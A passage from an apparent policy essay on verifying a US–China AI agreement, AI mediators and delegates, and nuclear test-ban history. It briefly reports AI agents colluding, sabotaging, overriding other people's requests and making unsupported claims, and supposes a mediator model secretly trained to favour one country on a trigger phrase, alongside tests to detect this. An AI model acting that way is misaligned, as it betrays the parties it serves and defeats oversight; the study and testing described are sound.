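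Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches to verification that they regard as complementary: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Of the methods covered earlier, inspections and interviews fit best under oversight, cryptographic proofs under proof, and chip features, taps and power meters under infrastructure. A treaty would probably need all three. An inspector can find an unexplained cable but can't tell which model a server is running by looking at it, and a proof about one model provides no information about a server the operator never declared.

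They also take up "mutually trusted R&D", meaning research on verification that both countries would be willing to rely on. They caution that the mechanisms differ in maturity, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research and testing, as well as the involvement of public authorities and people in the industry. That involvement may be the hardest part to secure, because scholars can agree on a claim worth checking, but only a company or a government can offer a data centre in which to check it.

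Several of the co-authors had already studied cooperation between rivals. Jeffrey Ding wrote the article on how the United States shared designs for nuclear weapon locks, and Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann worked with Bucknall and colleagues on which kinds of AI safety research rivals could share. The paper extends this research, now with Chinese co-authors, but doesn't commit either government to anything.

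Official backing would make a practical difference. Dahlman, who later chaired the Group of Scientific Experts, thought the group's link to the disarmament conference allowed governments to pay for stations and tests as well as send people to meetings. The AI talks that the U.S. and Chinese governments announced in September 2026 could provide such a link (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, proposes a joint technical working group that would meet regularly to compare ways of testing AI models and reporting incidents. This group could also discuss verification.

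Xiao, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua, also warns that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet. Some may worry that joining a technical discussion will make it harder for them to travel later. She suggests meeting online or in third countries. A shared testbed would need engineers in the same building for months, so travel restrictions would hinder joint development more than they would a joint paper.

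### Parallel work with exchanged results

Some proposals avoid most of these difficulties by having each country do its own research and tell the other what it has learned. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this "AI safety in parallel". Each government would reduce the risks from its own AI systems because doing so serves its national security, whatever the other does. The two would share warnings about new threats and some methods of testing for dangerous abilities.

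Sheehan argues that technical conversations reveal whether the other side has thought seriously about a problem, though he doesn't expect either side to take the other's word for anything. If an official claimed to have a working system for detecting hidden training, a few questions about its false alarms would show whether anybody had built one. These conversations give each side evidence of the other's competence, but they don't rule out cheating.

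His proposal concerns AI safety in general, and he thinks binding agreements are probably not feasible for now. The Institute for Progress applies a similar idea to verification. It wants the two governments to discuss which technologies they would use and whether they or a third party would do the checking, so that each can account for the answers in its own research. It also wants the ten members of an international network of AI institutes to work with China on common verification techniques.

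Even a short conversation could prevent expensive mistakes. If Chinese officials said they would never accept an American device that touches unencrypted traffic, American engineers could redesign the gateway before building it. If both sides preferred to have an outside body do the checking, somebody could start training the engineers that body would need.

Parallel work also suits designs like the gateway, in which each side relies only on its own processors. Two countries could agree on the data format and the glass parts between their devices, then build the processors separately. After that, they would need to meet only to check that the devices work together.

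A small joint test could follow. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections for medium-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range missiles, where more was at stake. Baker recommends starting with a limited verification system for AI whose legal powers let governments close the gaps quickly once they want to. One cluster in a third country, with taps from both sides, could be a first step.

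### Speed, leakage and acceptance

The waiting-time model can compare the three arrangements, using invented but plausible numbers. Suppose a country working alone needs two years to get a tool ready. As in the earlier example, its rival then needs a year to inspect and test the tool and another year to install it.

Parallel work adds six months to the research because the two sides exchange results and adjust their designs. The rival has already built and attacked its own version, so inspection and testing take only three months and acceptance takes fifteen months in total. Joint work takes four years, half of it spent agreeing on the project. But acceptance then takes nine months, because the engineers have already installed the equipment together at a test site, which also cuts installation to six months.

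| Arrangement | Research | Acceptance | Expected years to adoption, willingness rate 0.2 | Expected years to adoption, willingness rate 1 | What the rival learns during the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 2 years | 2 years | 7.4 | 4.1 | Only what the developer publishes |
| Parallel | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | 6.8 | 3.8 | Test results, error rates and preferred designs |
| Joint | 4 years | 0.75 years | 7.0 | 4.8 | Working methods and details of the shared hardware |

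If the parties are slow to become willing, joint work is about four months faster than solo work, even though the research takes twice as long. Much of the extra research time overlaps with the wait for willingness, while all the time saved by the shorter acceptance period comes off the total. If the parties become willing within a year on average, joint work is almost eight months slower, because they would often be waiting for the tool.

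The two years allowed for setting up a joint project may be optimistic. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* estimates that the official US–Chinese process on AI safety will need at least one to two years, and that process would only be the beginning. Efforts on nuclear disarmament verification have moved more slowly. VERTIC was holding consultations on a scientific group for this purpose in 2017, and VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* describes another consultation, on a proposal by Brazil and Norway, in June 2024. If willingness develops slowly, joint research loses its advantage over solo work once it takes more than about four years and seven months.

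Timing matters even more if political openings close. Suppose again that they last two and a half years on average. If one comes two years from now, the chance that it lasts long enough is 45 per cent with solo work, 50 per cent with parallel work and 33 per cent with joint work, because the joint tool would still be two years from ready. If the opening comes in four years, the chance is 45 per cent with solo work, 61 per cent with parallel work and 74 per cent with joint work. Joint development is therefore a better choice for a government that expects to need the tool in the 2030s than for one that expects a crisis in 2028.

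On these numbers, the Institute for Progress is right to put speed ahead of joint development if an agreement may be needed soon. Its footnote is a less convincing argument against letting other governments see the research, since parallel work does better than solo work in both columns. The institute's proposal for talks with China would provide some of that benefit.

Parallel work depends on the rival taking part. If American engineers spend six months exchanging results and the Chinese side never builds anything, acceptance still takes two years. If willingness to sign develops slowly, the failed attempt delays adoption by about two months, whereas Chinese participation would bring adoption forward by seven. The attempt is therefore worthwhile if the chance of Chinese participation is at least one in four. If willingness develops quickly, the chance has to be about 60 per cent, because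 losing six months matters more when the parties are nearly ready to sign.

The model leaves out leakage, which could rule out even a fast arrangement. Sheehan suggests comparing how much a shared technique improves safety with how much it improves capability, and would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. Most verification methods would pass this test easily, so the main danger is that visiting engineers would learn other secrets or plant backdoors.

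The choice of hardware can reduce that danger. Amodo's pilot uses NVIDIA H200s, and the US government has approved sales of that chip to China. A joint project on a rack of H200s would therefore reveal little about the chip that Chinese engineers couldn't learn from ones they had bought. If the rack were in a third country and ran only published models, neither side would have to let the other into a working data centre before deciding to sign an agreement.

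## AI tools for negotiation and mediation

Two governments could use a test cluster in a third country to show that their equipment works, but they would still have to agree on what the equipment should check and what limits to set. AI tools may help with that negotiation. An AI mediator drafts statements that a divided group can accept, an AI delegate bargains for one side, and a confidential intermediary reads both sides' secrets and reports only the answer they agreed to share.

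Two flatmates can try an AI negotiation or mediation tool without asking anyone else's permission, which makes experiments easy to run. The subjects so far have mostly been volunteers, students and office workers, so the results are only indirect evidence about rival governments.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who argued that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. Groups, usually of five, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

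The members never talked to one another. Each wrote a short opinion in private, and a language model drafted several possible group statements. A second model used each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts. The machine counted these predictions as votes in a ranked-choice election and showed the group the leading drafts. The members then ranked these drafts, criticised the winner in private and received revised versions.

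*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that counting rankings makes it harder to win by exaggerating than adding up scores does. Suppose two members would score draft A at 6 and draft B at 5, and a third would score A at 5 and B at 6. A wins on total score by 17 to 16. If the third member exaggerates by scoring A at 0 and B at 10, B wins by 20 to 12. In a count of rankings, A wins by two votes to one whether or not the third member exaggerates.

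To compare the machine with people, the researchers added a sixth person to each of 75 groups to write rival statements. This person received some training and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were about a fifth longer, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

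The groups also became less divided. Agreement, measured as the share of members on one side of a question minus the share on the other, rose by about eight percentage points. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves this figure by 40 points, so the average effect was roughly one person changing sides for every five groups. Agreement did not change among 372 other people who only read one another's opinions.

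The AI may not account for all of the convergence. Groups converged about as much when a human mediator's statement beat the AI's, which suggests that much of the effect comes from hearing each person privately and then proposing common ground. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, opinions on Brexit didn't change. Participants also faced no consequences for agreeing to a statement, whereas a government that accepts a limit on its computing power has to abide by it.

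The machine could in principle serve far larger groups. In 2026 Tessler and colleagues suggested dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then repeating the process among the tables, so that people could check the statements at every level. Everyone would still have to read and write, a burden that *Habermolt* (2026) tries to remove by having AI representatives deliberate for them.

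### Mediating a quarrel

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) tested an AI mediator in a harder setting, an online dispute over a basketball jersey. Each of the 164 participants played a seller whose customer, played by an AI model, wanted a refund. The seller and customer had posted hostile reviews of each other, and sellers earned a real-money bonus for getting what they had said they wanted.

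Some disputes had an AI mediator, some had a novice human mediator and some had none. The mediators could see how much each side cared about the refund, the reviews and an apology, and could step in after any message.

| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal | Share of openings used to suggest a trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% | 38% |
| None | 59 | 54% | – |
| Novice human | 50 | 58% | 7% |

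The AI mediator's messages lowered sellers' average negative emotion from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while human mediators made no clear difference. Another AI model scored the emotions, and its scores for anger agreed only moderately with people's. The AI mediator also seemed to help the two sides get more out of a deal when they cared about different things, although the evidence for this was borderline.

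It is unclear whether the AI helped more people reach a deal. With groups this small, the failure rates would have had to differ by about 18 percentage points to stand out from chance, but the gap between the AI and no mediator was only 7 points. The human mediators were untrained crowd workers, so the study can't show how the AI compares with a professional.

### Bargaining through delegates

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its Claude models buy and sell employees' belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to trade, and that Claude agents then negotiated for them without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

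In parallel runs, a stronger model represented some employees and a weaker one represented others. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. It sold a broken bicycle for $65, while the weaker model sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Yet employees gave the two models' deals nearly identical fairness ratings, so people represented by a weaker model may never find out that they are at a disadvantage.

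A delegate also needs accurate information about what its owner wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), delegates traded books after a five-minute chat with each owner. When delegate and owner separately ranked the same ten books, they agreed on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Missing information about the owners did more harm than poor bargaining. A foreign ministry could give its delegate thousands of pages to read, but it might not want to write down which concessions it would make.

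People don't necessarily choose the kind of AI help that works best for them. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played three-person bargaining games with an AI that could advise them, comment on their ideas or act for them. They liked the adviser best but did best when the AI acted for them, because with the other two kinds of help they often changed or ignored good proposals. Governments would almost certainly insist on an adviser, and so might give up some of the benefit.

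*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining between firms, points out that a bad delegate can hand value to the other side, waste it through delay, or accept a deal that is worse than no deal. A firm that uses the same delegate with thousands of suppliers can repeat the same mistake thousands of times.

Separate delegates may also be worse for the group than a single shared agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated people sharing resources such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each person had a separate agent. Some agents stalled as the teams grew, overrode other people's requests or made unsupported claims about them. A designated leader and clear priorities helped agents share a budget. The study covered everyday tasks with simulated users. Still, its finding is a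 problem for anyone hoping to avoid the need for mutual consent, because each side can appoint its own delegate but a shared agent needs everybody's approval.

### What a confidential intermediary could do

In the 1963 deadlock over nuclear test inspections, Moscow offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Suppose Moscow would have accepted as many as six and Washington as few as four (these limits are invented). Neither could have said so without weakening its position. If each had told a confidential intermediary its true limit, the intermediary could have proposed five. If the limits hadn't overlapped, the intermediary would have reported only that no deal was possible.

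Even a single number can reveal one side's limit to the other. If the intermediary always picks the midpoint between the two limits, and Moscow's limit is six and the answer is five, Moscow can work out that Washington would have accepted four. Picking at random from the numbers acceptable to both sides would reveal less.

Secrecy doesn't make the parties honest, either. Moscow could falsely claim that its limit was four, which would lower the midpoint from five to four. If Washington also falsely claimed to need six, the intermediary would find no overlap, and both would lose a deal they wanted.

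Better AI can't fully solve this problem. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, no voluntary scheme can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. In the textbook case, each valuation is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100. The best possible scheme completes a trade only if the buyer values the item at least £25 more than the seller does. It misses the 44 per cent of worthwhile trades with the least to gain, so the parties still get 84 per cent of the possible benefit.

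In *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, accepts that lying to a mediator will sometimes help the liar. It hopes for designs in which lying rarely helps, or helps only a little.

A similar intermediary could check whether the parties keep a deal. In Forethought's sketch, two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on its questions. One of them opens all its data to the auditor, which answers the questions, reports whether anyone seemed to be hiding or distorting evidence, and then deletes the data. The other organisation would get the answers without seeing the data, much as an information barrier lets inspectors verify a warhead without seeing its design. Rivals would also need to run the auditor on hardware that both could trust.

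### Forethought's case for early pilots

The auditor is one of six tools that Forethought describes, roughly from most to least achievable today. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) places them in a larger collection of ideas for using AI to help people reason and cooperate.

| Tool | What it would do | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Fast facilitation | Interview 3 to 300 people privately and revise a proposal until it has broad support | Users who lie or manipulate the AI |
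| Automated negotiation | Let delegates bargain through a neutral mediator | Security, and delegates that truly serve their owners |
| Easy arbitration | Settle contract disputes cheaply, with appeals to humans | Proof of neutrality, and recognition by courts |
| Background networking | Find people who would gain from meeting | Protecting privacy without hiding criminals |
| Structured transparency | Compare an institution's public claims with its internal records | Falsified records, and the need for new laws |
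| Confidential monitoring | Audit secret data and report only agreed answers | Very high reliability |

Forethought says that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation doesn't exist yet. It wants people to start with small matters, such as the temperature of an office, where a leak would do little harm. An AI arbitrator could also decide each case alongside a human arbitrator, whose ruling would stand. Pilots would expose unforeseen problems and give people time to build the confidence they need before they let an AI settle anything important.

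Forethought also expects somebody to build most of these tools anyway, so early projects can influence which versions appear and who gets them. This weakens the case for paying to speed up the popular ones. If firms will buy automated negotiation because it saves money, a charity's grant may not speed it up much. Forethought expects slower adoption in diplomacy, and thinks confidential monitoring will need government or philanthropic money because its benefits are widely spread. A funder interested in agreements between states should probably start with diplomacy and monitoring.

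### The same tools can serve a conspiracy

Forethought warns that confidential coordination tools could help companies fix prices, criminals organise and small groups plot coups. Conspirators, like rivals, take a risk when they are the first to propose cooperation. An officer who suggests a coup risks arrest if a colleague reports it. An intermediary that asked each officer privately, and revealed the answers only if enough said yes, would remove much of that risk. Similarly, two firms could agree on a high price through a shared intermediary without sending each other messages that a regulator could find.

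AI agents may also collude without being asked to. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion, sabotage and failures to coordinate in experiments on groups of Claude agents.

Forethought calls this an open question but still thinks that speeding up some of these tools would do more good than harm, because honest people could also use them to organise against plotters, and because AI companies may need better coordination to avoid a reckless race. The danger varies considerably between tools. A cartel would have little use for a mediator whose discussions are public, but confidentiality makes a mediator useful to rivals and cartels alike. An operator could keep records for a court to open, but a government would then hesitate to tell that mediator its real limits. Network taps pose less of this dilemma, since a device that reports what a data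 centre is doing would be little help in planning a coup.

### Whose consent each use needs

| Use | Who has to agree | What the other side can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing for talks | The user | Nothing |
| Delegate | The user, and a counterpart willing to deal with it | To negotiate with an AI |
| Shared mediator | Every party | The model, the operator or the rules |
| Confidential auditor | Every party, for as long as the checks last | Access to the data |

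One side can use an AI to prepare for a negotiation without telling anyone. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), 38 students prepared for an imaginary argument with a roommate over chores, guests and noise by talking to an AI or a human mediator for eight to ten minutes. Before and after, they reported how prepared they felt to understand the other person. A foreign ministry could do the same before talks on data-centre inspections, with an AI playing the other government. This would not necessarily bring an agreement closer, since a well-prepared side may press harder for its own terms.

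Small groups can also adopt a shared mediator long before any state does, because a mediator that settles an argument between two flatmates is useful even if nobody else adopts it. By contrast, an agreement on network taps among small countries would achieve little if the United States and China stayed out.

Even in small groups, some people will refuse AI mediation. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of AI in public deliberation, describes a study in which people were less willing to take part if AI ran the discussion, especially if they already distrusted AI. The study didn't show them any AI statements, which might have changed some minds. But if the sceptics stay away, even a fair mediator will produce a statement that leaves out their views.

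### What the parties need to know before they agree

Governments will care whose model is used to negotiate or mediate. In Project Deal, the stronger model got better prices, and the side with the weaker model didn't notice. This suggests that a country with weaker AI would have good reason to avoid having AI delegates negotiate against each other. It would also hesitate to accept a mediator built by its rival. Choosing a model from a third country would help, but if that model handles some kind of dispute badly, every mediator built on it is likely to have the same weakness.

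The parties also have to believe that the mediator is neutral, and neutrality can be partly measured. In the Habermas Machine experiments, people in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. Their views had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent after the round of criticism. Whether that is fairer is a matter of opinion. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises critics' arguments that the machine's goal, training data and voting rule all build in a view of what deliberation is for, and that even aiming for consensus is not neutral. In a negotiation, a mediator that always looks for the middle rewards whichever side starts with the more extreme demand.

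An AI mediator's neutrality can conflict with its usefulness. *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026) gave 12 students an AI mediator during a scripted disagreement and then asked them to help design better ones. The more actively a mediator guided or challenged the team, the more its neutrality came into question. The AI in the jersey dispute was promising largely because it suggested trade-offs, which is the kind of active help most likely to raise such doubts.

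The students also wanted to control how their private reflections became public. A government has much more at stake, because its true bargaining limits would be among the most valuable secrets its rival could steal. The operator of an AI mediator can usually read everything the parties type, and a government that can't inspect the servers has little reason to trust a promise to delete the data afterwards.

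Finally, parties consent more easily if they can reject the result. The Habermas Machine only proposes statements. Forethought's arbitrator could release money from escrow as soon as it ruled, although the parties could appeal to a human or a court. No court can reliably force states to comply, so a binding AI ruling would depend on their willingness to follow it, as any treaty does. In the adoption game, an advisory mediator lowers *c*, the cost of consenting, because a government that dislikes the proposal can walk away. But it can't take back what it told the mediator, so the risk of a leak remains.

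### Which one-sided steps help most

A single developer can publish an AI mediator for everyone to use. If the model is open, so that anyone can download and run it, a rival can study it on its own computers without revealing anything. Who built the model then matters less, but it still matters, because a developer could train it to favour one country whenever a certain phrase appears, and nobody can yet rule that out by inspecting the model. In a closed facility, each side could supply its own model to read the same inputs, and only proposals that both models rated as fair would be released.

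Neutrality tests make an open model more useful. A tester can give the mediator the same dispute twice with the countries' names swapped and, if the proposal changes, record which name got the better terms. In 100 such cases, a neutral mediator would usually favour a given country between 40 and 60 times by chance, so the test could easily miss a mediator that favours it 55 per cent of the time. In 1,000 cases, the usual range is 469 to 531, so a count of 550 would stand out. The rival can repeat the test with disputes it keeps secret, so that the developer can't train the model to pass.

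Low-stakes use provides evidence that a laboratory can't, such as whether people are still keeping their agreements a year later. It provides much less evidence about security, because people in small disputes are unlikely to hire hackers to find out what the other side told the mediator. A good record in small disputes may be enough to persuade companies and local groups to use these tools, since what they mainly lack is experience with them. Open models and repeatable tests probably do more to persuade rival governments, because a government can examine both before it agrees to anything.

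Governments could then try an AI mediator on a subject that involves no secrets. For example, it could draft shared definitions from the separate Tsinghua and Brookings reports on AI terminology, and either side could reject the result without giving anything up.

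## Why a ready tool may still not be adopted

A government would give up almost nothing by trying an AI mediator on shared definitions, but much more by accepting a limit on its weapons or its AI. Governments have left agreements on such limits unfinished for years after they had the means to verify them. The US Senate took sixteen years to approve the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, although it restricted only explosions large enough for seismometers worldwide to detect.

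### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974–1990

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974, limiting underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts how that limit was chosen. The head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100, but before the Soviets could reply, Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150 because the defense secretary insisted. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits. Van der Vink and Paine think the highest was chosen mainly because it interfered least with American weapons development.

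Jimmy Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate because he wanted a complete ban on testing. Because one third of the senators plus one can block a treaty, supporters of a complete ban feared that opponents would use the vote to attach conditions ruling out such a ban. The Reagan and Bush administrations opposed a complete ban. They said the smaller treaty had to come first, and that the United States could not yet verify it. So both supporters and opponents of a complete ban had reasons to leave the smaller treaty unratified. Meanwhile, both governments said they were respecting the limit, and together they set off almost 500 nuclear explosions from 1976 to 1990.

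The dispute was over how accurately seismologists could measure the size of a 150-kiloton explosion, and much of it concerned the rock under the test sites. Nobody doubted that the United States could detect such an explosion. American seismologists had known since 1965 that a formula based on tests in Nevada's hot rock overestimates the size of explosions elsewhere. That year, the United States set off an 80-kiloton bomb under an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons.

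The remedy is to subtract a correction from the magnitude before converting it into a yield. In 1977 a panel advising the Air Force office that monitored Soviet tests agreed unanimously that the office's estimates needed such a correction. But the panel wanted to be sure it never underestimated a Soviet test, so it recommended a correction only about half as large as the seismic data suggested.

Correcting for only half of a seismic bias can make legal nuclear tests look like violations. Suppose that an explosion in Kazakhstan registers 0.4 magnitude units higher than the same explosion would in Nevada, and that analysts subtract only 0.2. Under the Nevada formula published in 1981, the remaining 0.2 makes every explosion look 10^(0.2/0.81), or about 1.8, times as powerful as it was. A legal test of 100 kilotons then looks like 177 kilotons, and any test above 85 kilotons looks like a violation.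 From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

The treaty required each side to disclose the yields of two past tests for each distinct testing area, which would have let the other side calibrate its formula and could have helped settle the matter. But the exchange was due only on ratification, so senators who hesitated because the measurements were inaccurate would get the data to improve them only after approving the treaty. The two governments did not exchange the data until June 1988.

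### The official case, and how well it holds up

Officials in the Reagan administration gave a different account. Robert Barker, who led the American side in the testing talks, told Senate committees in 1987 that a Soviet test with an estimated yield of 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. He also argued that cheating mattered more than in 1974 because Soviet warheads had become smaller, so a secret test of 300 to 450 kilotons would come close to the full yield of many of them. William Burns, director of the arms control agency, said in 1988 that the aim was to "verify beyond reasonable doubt that the Soviet Union is complying". He said the United States could not do that, which was why it considered violations likely.

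Barker's point about smaller warheads is reasonable. Burns's argument is much weaker, because being unable to prove compliance isn't evidence of a violation. Barker's range was also misleading. If estimates are accurate to within a factor of two, a 300-kiloton test has only about one chance in forty of looking like 150 kilotons or less, and the same chance of looking like more than 600. A country that cheats can't choose the direction of the error. A 200-kiloton test would look legal about one time in five, but five such tests would all look legal only about one time in 2,500.

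That calculation covers only random error. A wrong correction for the rock shifts every estimate in the same direction, so averaging over more tests doesn't remove the error. Officials who distrusted the correction therefore had a good reason to want measurements from inside the Soviet Union.

But the US government passed up several chances to get seismic stations in the Soviet Union. In 1979, during talks on a complete nuclear test ban, American negotiators proposed a station at Obninsk, near Moscow. The Soviets accepted a few months later, but by then the United States had tightened its technology export controls because of the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan and would not supply the equipment. In 1987 members of Congress proposed twelve American stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the idea while criticising seismologists for having no hard data from there. In June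 1988 the administration told a House committee that such stations "would serve no practical purpose", and also that there was too little data to support the accuracy seismologists claimed.

The joint experiment of 1988 then embarrassed the administration. According to press reports, CORRTEX, the cable method that American officials preferred, measured the American explosion in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty's limit. Soviet seismologists estimated 140. The State Department said the test had complied with the treaty. It was probably right, since the readings exceeded the limit by less than CORRTEX's margin of error, but the government had judged Soviet tests more strictly.

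Van der Vink and Paine conclude that opponents of a complete ban exaggerated the uncertainty to delay one. They point out that the agencies that decided whether a test ban was verifiable also opposed further limits on testing. Unnamed White House officials told *Scientific American* in 1988 that they hoped an appearance of progress would draw attention away from supporters of a complete ban.

Paine and van der Vink both had a stake in the dispute. Paine worked for the NRDC, which had set up the stations in Kazakhstan, and van der Vink worked for a research consortium that was installing more of them. But Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had also found that well-calibrated seismology could be about as accurate as CORRTEX. When administration witnesses called its study flawed, a House committee asked for their evidence and received none. The case that monitoring was adequate is therefore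 strong, but the evidence about motives is weaker, and some people who doubted the measurements were probably sincere. The Senate had twice failed to finish its work on the treaty while members worried about accuracy, yet it approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September 1990, with new verification rules attached.

### A monitoring network without a treaty in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a far better monitoring system and a weaker legal position. The planned system includes 170 seismic stations, 11 that detect underwater explosions, 60 that detect very low-pitched sound in the air, and 80 that sample the air for radioactive material, with 16 laboratories to analyse the samples. Most are running. In 2006, when the network was far from complete, it detected North Korea's first nuclear test, which had a yield of less than one kiloton.

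The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. The US Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents argued that a country could cheat by hiding small tests, and that the United States might need to test its own ageing warheads. Better monitoring can address only the first argument. Monitoring could not resolve India's objection either, since India refused to sign because the nuclear powers would not commit to a timetable for disarmament.

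Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, which left nine of the 44 required ratifications missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States had signed but had no ratification in effect, and India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed. The rule was always demanding. If each of the 44 states had an independent 95 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all would ratify would be about 10 per cent.

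Governments already benefit a good deal from the treaty, even though it has not taken effect. Host countries let the stations operate, and members receive the data. Countries that have signed the treaty are also expected not to defeat its purpose in the meantime. But until it takes effect, no member can demand an on-site inspection, even if the network detects a suspicious tremor.

### Is technology or politics holding up an AI agreement?

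People who want an AI agreement disagree about what is missing. Some think it is technology, because the methods available now would put foreign inspectors inside data centres that may also do commercial, military and intelligence work, and governments will not agree to that. The AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" seem to lean this way, since they asked for better tools first. Daley comes close to this view. He describes the engineering task as separating evidence of compliance from the secrets around it, and says it is still conjecture whether anyone can do this against a state.

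Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They write that their intrusive plan would be technically sufficient if governments carried it out today, but that the political will does not exist. The plan prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Running at half their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about four years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

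Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Later, tamper-resistant features inside the chips would allow more uses with fewer inspections. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up some useful AI, surrender the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk leaking sensitive information. They accept this because they think the alternative could be human extinction.

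The two views differ less than they seem to, because the amount of technology a government needs depends on how much it wants the agreement. In the adoption game, a government consents if its confidence in the other side exceeds the cost of consenting divided by the benefit. Suppose that admitting inspectors to data centres has a cost of 8. A government that sees a benefit of 100 needs just over 8 per cent confidence. One that sees a benefit of 10 needs just over 80 per cent, but better tools that cut the cost to 2 would lower this to just over 20 per cent. A government that sees a benefit of 1 will refuse with or without the better tools, because the cost exceeds the benefit either way. Scher and colleagues are addressing governments like the first, while most verification engineers are designing tools for governments like the second.

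The arms control record offers some evidence on which obstacle usually matters more.

| Agreement | Could the available tools check it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on tests in the air, in space and under water, 1963 | Largely, from outside | In force within months |
| Ban on underground tests, 1963 | Only in part | Left out of the treaty |
| 150-kiloton limit, 1974 | Yes, within a factor of about two | Observed, but not ratified until 1990 |
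| Ban on medium-range missiles, 1987 | Only after negotiators had designed the checks | Signed nearly three years after talks resumed |
| Checks on surplus plutonium, 1996–2002 | Largely | Never used |
| Complete test ban, 1996 | Yes, except perhaps for very small tests | Not in force |

Missing technology explains the 1963 failure to ban underground tests better than it explains any other case in the table, but even then the two sides were only four inspections a year apart. In the third, fifth and sixth rows, governments had most of the tools they needed and held back for other reasons. On medium-range missiles, Soviet policy changed first and the engineering followed.

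But the table probably understates the importance of technology, because it includes only agreements that governments thought worth negotiating or preparing for. Diplomats may never propose a treaty that nobody knows how to check. Biological weapons are a partial example. Governments banned them without an international verification system, and later talks on adding one failed. Drawing on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, Daley explains that verification is difficult partly because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. But he thinks ordinary politics also contributed to the failure, including disputes over commercial secrets and export controls.

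### When readiness made governments more willing

Better tools did win people over in some of these cases. The sensor at the missile factory gave American officials a kind of inspection they could accept at home. In 1990, new rules for measuring explosions satisfied senators who had worried about accuracy. In both cases, a government already wanted the agreement, and the tool addressed a specific objection from people whose support the government needed.

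A convincing verification system may not be enough to get an AI treaty through the US Senate. A treaty needs 67 votes if all 100 senators are present. Suppose 55 senators support the treaty, 25 oppose it whatever it says, and 20 like the idea but think China would cheat. The verification system could bring the total to 75. If 40 senators oppose any treaty, the same system could bring the total to at most 60, and the treaty would fail. Nobody can know in advance which Senate will be voting, so the research is worth the same effort in both cases.

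A less ambitious agreement might need less willingness. Daley considers one in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let monitors check them, with no ban on any particular model. Each side could keep developing AI and would be less likely to face a nasty surprise. He thinks this is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. A government that hopes to win outright would gain nothing by warning its rival.

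### How research can delay an agreement

Research gives a reluctant government a respectable reason to wait. Instead of defending its opposition to a treaty, it can say that it can't verify compliance yet and call for another study. The claim may be true, but if nobody has specified how accurate the verification tool must be, the government can reject any result as not good enough.

A variation on the waiting-time model shows how much delay such a pause can cause. Suppose governments could sign an agreement based on inspectors today, and they become willing to do so at a rate of one in ten per year. A five-year research programme would produce better tools and double that rate. Suppose also that acceptance takes one year.

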